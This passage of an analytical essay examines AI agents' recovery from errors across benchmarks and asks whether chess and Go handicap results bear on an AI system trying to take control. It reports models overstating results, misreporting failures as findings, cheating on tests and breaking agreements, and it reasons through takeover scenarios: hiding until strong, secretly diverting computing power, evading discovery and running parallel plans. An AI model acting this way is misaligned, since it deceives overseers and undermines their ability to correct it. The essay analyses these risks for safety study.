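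A time horizon measures final success, so an agent that makes five mistakes and fixes them all does as well as one that makes none. Long tasks seem to require some recovery, since METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR listed better adaptation to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons were growing. But time horizons alone can't show how much of that growth comes from better recovery and how much from making fewer mistakes.

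#### The halving rule

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple account of how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. Success then halves with each added stretch of a certain length, the agent's half-life. If the half-life is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

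2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and one-sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. These rates follow from the chain formula, with task length measured in minutes instead of steps.

Newer analysis doesn't support the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a finding by Gus Hamilton that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton used a more flexible formula, which one can write as

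2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* = 1 gives back the constant rate and a smaller *k* means that the rate falls. For every model Hamilton examined, *k* was clearly below 1, typically about 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. The table applies the formula to three workers who all complete half of their two-hour tasks.

| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | Human (*k* = 0.37) |
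| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Assuming a constant rate therefore greatly understates the chance of success on long tasks and overstates it on short ones. The difference is extreme at high reliability. The agent with a constant rate could succeed 99% of the time on tasks of a little under two minutes, but the typical agent could do so only on tasks of about six seconds. The six-second figure is unreliable, though, because the curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% length about 20 times as long.

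A falling hourly failure rate doesn't show that an agent recovers from errors. The data compare tasks of different lengths and don't follow the agent through any one task, so differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent never recovers from anything, but half of its tasks of each length happen to suit it and it always completes them. On the rest, it has a half-life of one hour. Its success rate then falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, from 75% on one-hour tasks to 63% on two-hour tasks and 56% on three-hour tasks.

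METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with unlimited fresh attempts and someone to pick out the successful ones, it would succeed on only about two thirds of the tasks. Newer models succeed on many more of them.

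METR also warns that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In its earlier work, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they may also find it harder to notice their errors on such tasks.

### Errors that breed errors

An agent's own mistakes can make its next steps worse. The software agents described earlier erred far more often right after a wrong step, but this is weak evidence of the effect, because a difficult task could cause both errors. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect directly. They had language models keep a running total over many turns, a simple task, then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured the models' accuracy on later turns.

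The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models had the same problem. One explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, perhaps because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely ones.

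This experiment comes closer to measuring recovery than a time horizon does, because the researchers controlled the error and observed what followed. It measures whether the error leads to mistakes in later steps, but it doesn't test whether a model finds and repairs the original mistake. A model could do every later step correctly and still end with a wrong total because it never corrected the first error.

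#### A year of running a vending machine

Errors have much more time to build up in Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. A language model runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Version 2 adds failed deliveries, hostile suppliers and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the final balance, averaged over five runs.

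In August 2026 Andon Labs published results from a competitive version of its vending simulation, in which models ran rival machines and could email each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so a model that had relied on the agreement would have had to change its plan. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the version without rivals, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Claude's balance because competition lowers everyone's profits.

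The first version, from February 2025, produced the clearest examples of failed recovery. Every model went wrong in some runs, usually after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and the models rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. When it could not restock the machine, it concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. The daily fee of $2 continued, and the model tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

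The original error was harmless, and the model had plenty of time to fix it by waiting for the delivery and checking again. The error became fatal only because the model based each new decision on a false assumption without rechecking it.

Early agents did no better with real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents managed small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and none made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, but we can't tell from an average balance how much of the improvement came from better recovery. Four runs that end with $5,000 and one that falls to zero have the same average as five runs that end with $4,000. To measure recovery, Andon Labs could introduce the same failed delivery into half the runs and compare the balances a month later.

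### Games with unknown rules

Unlike the vending task, the small interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. An agent has to try actions, work out what they do, discover what counts as winning and then plan a way to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%.

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the Claude result. So AI agents can now play well without being given the rules or having practised the game millions of times.

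With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. MindStudio, an AI software company, says OpenAI's setup for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9%, preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If the newer setup does the same, this memory may explain much of the 30-point gap. An agent that has lost track of why it tried something can easily repeat a failed experiment or abandon a good idea after one bad result.

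ARC Prize's test measures whether an agent completes each level and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline, so it rewards recovery only indirectly. An agent that makes a false start and then completes a level scores more than one that never completes it, but the wasted actions count against it. The scores don't show how many levels involved a false start, or how many of those the agent then completed.

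In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It can't have done this by trying things at random until something worked, so it must have learned quickly from its actions, including the ones that failed.

Still, the setbacks in these games are mild. The rules of each game are hidden but fixed, and an agent that gets stuck can restart the level. The agent also faces no intelligent opponent that watches its experiments and prepares a response.

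### Research work

An agent doing research has more freedom than in any of these tests, and often gets no clear signal that it has made a mistake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures again measure final success.

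The success rate also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Monitoring requires noticing when something goes wrong, so the higher figure is mildly encouraging evidence that agents can detect problems in other systems, though it is weaker evidence that they notice their own.

Evidence on recovery outside games is less favourable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by humans. These habits would limit recovery even where failure does little harm and trying again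 is easy, because a model that rates its first draft as good has no reason to make a second attempt.

In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra had seen the evidence that something was wrong but misunderstood it. Changing one setting and rerunning the experiment would have corrected the mistake.

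The grading in both rounds measures the quality of the finished work, not how many errors the models caught. A model that sets the budget too low, then corrects the mistake and reruns the experiment, would get full marks. Reports are also more likely to include examples like this one than quiet corrections.

Repeated experiments alone don't solve the problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, which gave them many chances to drop an idea that wasn't working. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The study scores the final gain, and a lack of good ideas could explain most of the shortfall. But the models' reports also overstated their results, which would make it harder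 for the models, or anyone relying on them, to see that they needed another approach.

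## Whether results from closed games carry over to plans in the world

Robert Miles's comparison of humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster is mainly about prediction. The amateur can't predict which moves the grandmaster will win with, but can be nearly certain of losing. Miles concluded that there was little point in working through the details of a fight with such an AI.

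In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles told Shapira why he expects a large gap in ability, for reasons that don't depend on chess. Culture changes much faster than biology, so a species that became just intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation would build one before it could evolve much further. Humans are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence needed. Miles also noted that a large number of people can do far more than one person, so abilities well beyond one person's are clearly possible. This also helps the human side, because in a conflict with an AI system, the large number of people would start out against it.

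### Skill against a head start

titotal objects that Miles's comparison leaves out resources. By the same reasoning, Stockfish should obviously have beaten titotal without its queen, yet it won only one game in ten. titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources is always too large for intelligence to overcome, and that people working with a weaker but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one.

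titotal doesn't claim to know how large the imbalance would have to be. Human generals have won battles while badly outnumbered, so having 30% more people, the equivalent of titotal's extra queen, would not be nearly enough. titotal also grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But an AI system that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on humans for its electricity and computers.

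Readers soon criticised titotal's post for using Stockfish, an engine that doesn't set traps for weaker opponents. One reader compared Stockfish to an AI system that gives up on deceiving people because it assumes they are as clever as it is. After Leela's queen-odds version appeared, a reviewer called the post's main result "severely undermined".

The general conclusion still holds, since no program could win with only a king. But the head start an amateur needs changed a great deal when a different program played the same game. So even a reliable measurement of the advantage people need against one AI system may not apply to the next.

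A program can also learn to beat weaker opponents without a model of human mistakes. KataGo's main developer explained in comments that in some training games one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides have this information. The stronger side learns to seek positions where mistakes are likely, while the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. Both use the same network, so the weaker side learns to avoid any trick that works too well, which favours general methods over memorised ones.

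Several readers made the more basic objection that an AI system could choose when the contest begins. A chess engine can't hide its missing queen or postpone the game until it has another, but an AI system could behave well until it was strong enough to win. Noticing the deception would itself be a test of intelligence. One reader argued that a clever party with few resources would look for allies, hide and gather strength. If so, a story in which it starts an open war from a weak position has it playing worse than a sensible person would.

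Waiting is risky, though, because developers may retrain or replace the system in the meantime, and it has to keep its secret throughout. If the chance of discovery were 1% each week, a made-up figure, the system would have a 59% chance of remaining undiscovered after one year and 35% after two. titotal's argument depends on discovery coming early, and the critics' argument depends on it coming late or never. Chess can't help decide between them because both players know from the first move that they are opponents.

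One reader thought the experiment gave essentially no information about a real conflict. Another replied that repeated Stockfish wins from an overwhelming disadvantage would have been some evidence for Miles's side, so the actual result must be some evidence against it. The reply is correct, but the evidence is weak, since most people would have expected a large enough head start to matter.

### A prediction about grandmasters

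Before the Leela odds programs became well known, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum used chess to argue that even a superintelligent AI would have limits. It put AlphaZero's strength at about 3500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. By these estimates, AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7%.

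In blitz, this was wrong by about 900 points. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at queen odds, so a 2500-rated grandmaster would be only a slight favourite, with an expected score of 64%.

The same rule is much more accurate for long games. With a rook valued at the usual five pawns, it puts an engine without a rook at 2500. The estimate for Leela is about 2900 in blitz but 2400 in classical games. For two missing knights, the rule gives 2300 and the classical estimate is 2000. The rule therefore seems to overestimate the engine slightly in long games. There is no good classical figure for queen odds, but these results suggest that a grandmaster with enough time would still win easily.

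The pattern is similar in Go. One of titotal's critics wrote that KataGo, running on ordinary hardware, could give the world's best players a head start of three or four stones and have an even game. But in the 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo won 2–1 with a head start of only two stones and five hours to think in each game.

Whether people would have that much time in a real conflict is disputed. Chess players take turns, so an engine that calculates a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for the opponent to move. Another reader pointed out that outside a game, a fast AI system could take a thousand actions while a person took one. That would make the conflict more like blitz. But building a factory or winning an election takes months even for a fast system, and opponents can use that time to think.

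According to the forum essay, AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no shortcut to victory. It controlled the centre, gained space and attacked weaknesses, as human players do, but more consistently. This supports the view that strong programs win by accumulating advantages. It is weaker evidence about what an AI system would do in the world, because people had studied chess for centuries and may have left few shortcuts to find.

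In a 2025 post listed in Gwern's *'AI chess' directory*, Gillen graphed the Lichess games of LeelaPieceOdds, the version of Leela for larger handicaps. Gillen then considered whether the games bear on AI control, an approach that tries to get useful work from AI systems while restricting what they can do. These restrictions act as a handicap, but the chess results don't settle whether control will work. Gillen doubts that it will, yet mostly agrees with its supporters about how likely near-human AI systems are to escape.

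Gillen thinks the games are more useful to people who assume that structural advantages always beat intelligence. Gillen says that playing against Leela feels like playing while tired and making one blunder after another. Even so, Gillen suspects that the statistics make Leela look better than it is, and expects that further work could improve it only moderately.

One commenter on Gillen's post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, played against LeelaPieceOdds when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter won on about the tenth attempt, mainly by trading pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that even a novice could check each one. The commenter concluded that a superhuman search is much more powerful when it has many options to search. If that is right, defenders benefit from reducing the number of actions available to an AI system, even when they can't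 match its skill at choosing among them.

### Planning when the world is unpredictable

People disagree about whether having more options always helps the more intelligent side. One reader of titotal's post compared tic-tac-toe, chess and real life. Anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess has many more positions, so skill matters more, and the real world has vastly more than chess. On this view, people in the real world are like four-year-olds playing their third game of chess, and a modest advantage in intelligence could be decisive.

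Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about long-term planning. They accept that future AI systems may process information far better than people do, but argue that predictions become more uncertain the further ahead they look, and that past some point a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Computer models beat simple methods at forecasting the weather a few days ahead, but are hardly better for a particular day next year. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and replies is therefore much less useful in the world than in chess.

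They also argue that the fair comparison is between an AI system with long-term goals and people who have their own AI tools. Such tools could write software or design proteins without having long-term goals. If long-term planning gives little advantage, people with these tools could compete with that system.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

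In the Swedish data, chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so ability may matter more as an organisation grows. The men tested also differed from one another much less than Miles expects AI systems to differ from people.

Critics have replied that a planner only has to see further ahead than its opponent. A general who can forecast the weather one day further ahead than the enemy may gain a decisive advantage, even if neither can forecast it a year ahead. In a similar dispute between two commenters at Understanding AI, one argued that an AI system with far from perfect predictions could still defeat humanity if it was a lot better than people. The other replied that no system could know the starting conditions well enough to predict the results of wars or economic policies.

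Games with luck and hidden information offer a partial test. The Stratego program's results show that these features don't cancel out skill, but the Generals.io program's losses to weaker players show that they can make a single result unreliable. This gives some support to Barak and Edelman, at least for plans that depend on one contest. However, all these games have fixed rules, so they can't show how much worse prediction becomes when the rules are unknown.

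An agent can also reduce its need for prediction by controlling part of its surroundings, because it then doesn't have to predict how that part will behave. One of titotal's readers remarked that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. The reader was arguing that chaos limits the value of intelligence, but the remark also suggests a way around that limit. Gaining such control would take resources, though, and might attract attention.

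Even if Barak and Edelman are right to doubt that an AI system will outwit humanity with elaborate long-term plans, people may not be safe. A critic replying to *AI will change the world but won't take it over* on LessWrong shared that doubt, but worried about systems across the economy that learn from quick feedback and understand the details of their work very well, though they may be no better than people at long-term planning. Game results help little in assessing this risk, because game programs train for a single final goal.

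### What a program has before the first move

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, writes that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, while business, education and investing do not (Kasparov, 2017). He told Business Insider that machines reach a level people can't compete with wherever they operate within a known perimeter and towards a known final goal.

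An AI system doesn't know all the rules of the world, which makes long plans harder, though this is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. AI agents can now work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games by experimenting, but those games are far more forgiving than the world. People don't know all the rules either, but they wrote many of the laws and procedures that an AI system would have to get around to take over.

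Game programs also have an exact simulator. KataGo can compute exactly what the board would look like after a move, so only the opponent's reply is uncertain. A planner in the world would often be unsure about the effects of its own actions too. Even small errors about those effects add up over a long plan, and they do the most harm to brittle plans. A planner that checks the results after every step can correct its mistakes if they show up in time. Defenders also misjudge the effects of their actions, so this uncertainty doesn't always favour them.

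Practice is a larger difference, because game programs can train on millions of games. Barak and Edelman point out that a game program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do in the world. Long plans are even harder to learn from practice, because a learner gets little useful feedback if most of its attempts end early. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through 1,000 actions.

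An AI system could practise parts of a plan, such as programming or negotiation, during ordinary work. It would have far fewer chances to learn how governments, companies and the public respond together to a hostile AI. People lack that experience too. One reader of titotal's post thought existing institutions would be fairly easy to overthrow, and that they have survived only because no inhuman opponent has ever tried.

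The attacks on KataGo depended on having a copy of the program to practise against. People defending against an AI system may have the same advantage, because developers can run the system thousands of times, study its failures and retrain it, while the system has no copy of humanity to practise against. The advantage shrinks if the system behaves differently in tests from how it behaves outside them.

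Games also have a defined end. Once a chess program checkmates its opponent, the result is final, but an AI system that gained control would have to keep it. In the gambler's ruin model, its chance of keeping control would depend heavily on the size of its reserve. People would likewise have to stay on guard indefinitely. If an AI system became strong enough that nobody could oppose it, the contest would effectively be over, so the lack of a defined end protects people only before that point.

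### Starting forces and outside help

Most of the games in the earlier sections begin with equal forces. An AI system trying to gain control would probably begin with much less than its human opponents, which favours the humans. Odds chess reflects this imbalance better than ordinary chess, but its handicap is fixed before play starts, and the human can't give the program extra pieces by mistake.

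The researcher Carl Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that people could lose control of their AI systems relatively early without knowing it. Large server farms are few and easy to identify, so a hostile system would have a reason to avoid attention. People who received only good reports would keep supplying it with computers.

The failure would resemble KataGo's loss of a ring of stones, except that people would be the ones who stayed confident until it was too late. But an AI system could also make this mistake, believing it had gone unnoticed when investigators were already watching it.

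In the same conversation, Patel raised Miles's point about prediction, that a person can't describe exactly how an advanced chess program will beat them. Shulman answered that one can still describe the general pattern, in which strong players accumulate a better position and later convert it into captures and checks. If a takeover followed that pattern, the visible part would come last. The accumulation would still need money, access or influence, which people can look for.

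In conflicts outside games, people can also get help from computers, which would ruin a chess contest. A beginner with an extra rook who could copy Stockfish's moves would beat Leela almost every time. Barak and Edelman's argument about AI tools is essentially that nobody would forbid such help in a real conflict.

Counting outside help as an advantage assumes the helper is on the right side. Researchers have proposed testing this in chess by giving a player one randomly chosen adviser, who is much stronger than either player and may secretly want the advised player to lose. A deceptive adviser would give advice that seems good enough to follow. If people had to rely on AI advisers they couldn't trust, they would lose some of the advantage of outside help, and bad advice could leave them worse off than no advice.

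Barak and Edelman also note that teams of humans and engines used to beat engines alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans had become unnecessary. A team can still match the engine by copying its moves, but the human no longer adds anything, which matters if the defenders' tools are weaker than the system they face.

Treating humanity as a single chess player leaves out most of its options and exaggerates its unity. Defenders in the world can sometimes pause or even undo a move, whereas a chess player who loses a queen can't return to an earlier position. One of titotal's readers argued that Germany's forging of British banknotes in the Second World War could have nearly destroyed Britain's currency. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth to an earlier level,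 then issued more secure notes. But people have to agree on a response before they can carry it out, and an AI system might bargain with some of them separately.

### A detected theft of computing power

Suppose an AI system has been secretly using 1,000 of a company's processors, and engineers find unexplained programs running on 50 of them. If the engineers assume a fault caused the programs and stop them, the AI system loses 5% of its stolen computing power. This is like losing a pawn in chess, because the AI system is a little weaker, but its other resources work as before and the engineers have learned nothing about its intentions.

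Suppose instead that the engineers suspect the AI system. They can look for the other 950 processors, withdraw the system's access and warn other companies. The system at first loses the same 50 processors, but every later step of the plan becomes harder, including steps that don't involve computing.

The retry formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the plan has five steps left, each try succeeds 90% of the time, and one failure in five is fatal.

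| After the discovery | Success per try | Share of failures that are fatal | Chance of completing five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing lost | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 50 processors lost | 88% | 20% | 87% |
| Processors and secrecy lost | 60% | 50% | 24% |

Losing secrecy does more damage because it changes both numbers for every remaining step. A lost chess piece also weakens a player for the rest of the game, but the opponent was already trying to win and cannot call in more help. An engine's record of recovering from lost material is therefore poor evidence that an AI system could recover from being discovered.

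But discovery doesn't always lead to an effective response. The engineers might blame an outside thief or an employee, or they might suspect the AI system but lack the authority to shut it down, particularly if the company depends on it. A partial response could leave the system with most of its resources and a better idea of what the engineers can detect. In the table, if a defence reduces success only to 80% per try and one failure in five is fatal, the plan still has a 78% chance of success.

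An AI system could also pursue several plans at once, unlike an engine that plays on a single board. If ten independent plans each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. But if each also has a 30% chance of being discovered, the chance that all ten stay undiscovered is only 3%. Pursuing many plans therefore helps a great deal only if discovering one doesn't lead investigators to the rest.

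### Moves outside the rules and single attempts

A chess engine can't win by changing the rules, but an agent in the world may have options that its opponents never considered. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options people could not have imagined, and compares people trying to control it to ants trying to align humans with their interests. AI agents sometimes get around the rules of a task, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its tests. The side that is better at finding such options has an advantage. That might be the AI system, but people can also change laws, disconnect machines or cancel the project.

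Finally, nobody can replay a real conflict. It took titotal about 50 games to beat Stockfish at rook odds, and the novice who beat LeelaPieceOdds also lost repeatedly before winning. Pelrine learned the ring attack by studying games that a trained attacker had already won. People in a real conflict might not get to learn from a first defeat, so the rating at which a practised player breaks even could overstate how well they would do.

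The AI system would have the same problem, because its first serious attempt might also be its last, and a success rate from many games is weak evidence about whether that one attempt will work. Even a plan with a 90% chance of success would be a poor gamble for a system that could get most of what it wanted by continuing to cooperate.

Across many AI systems and many years, though, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows. If 100 systems each made one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. People could make later attempts less likely to succeed by learning from the failures they noticed, but later systems might be more capable, which would raise their chances.
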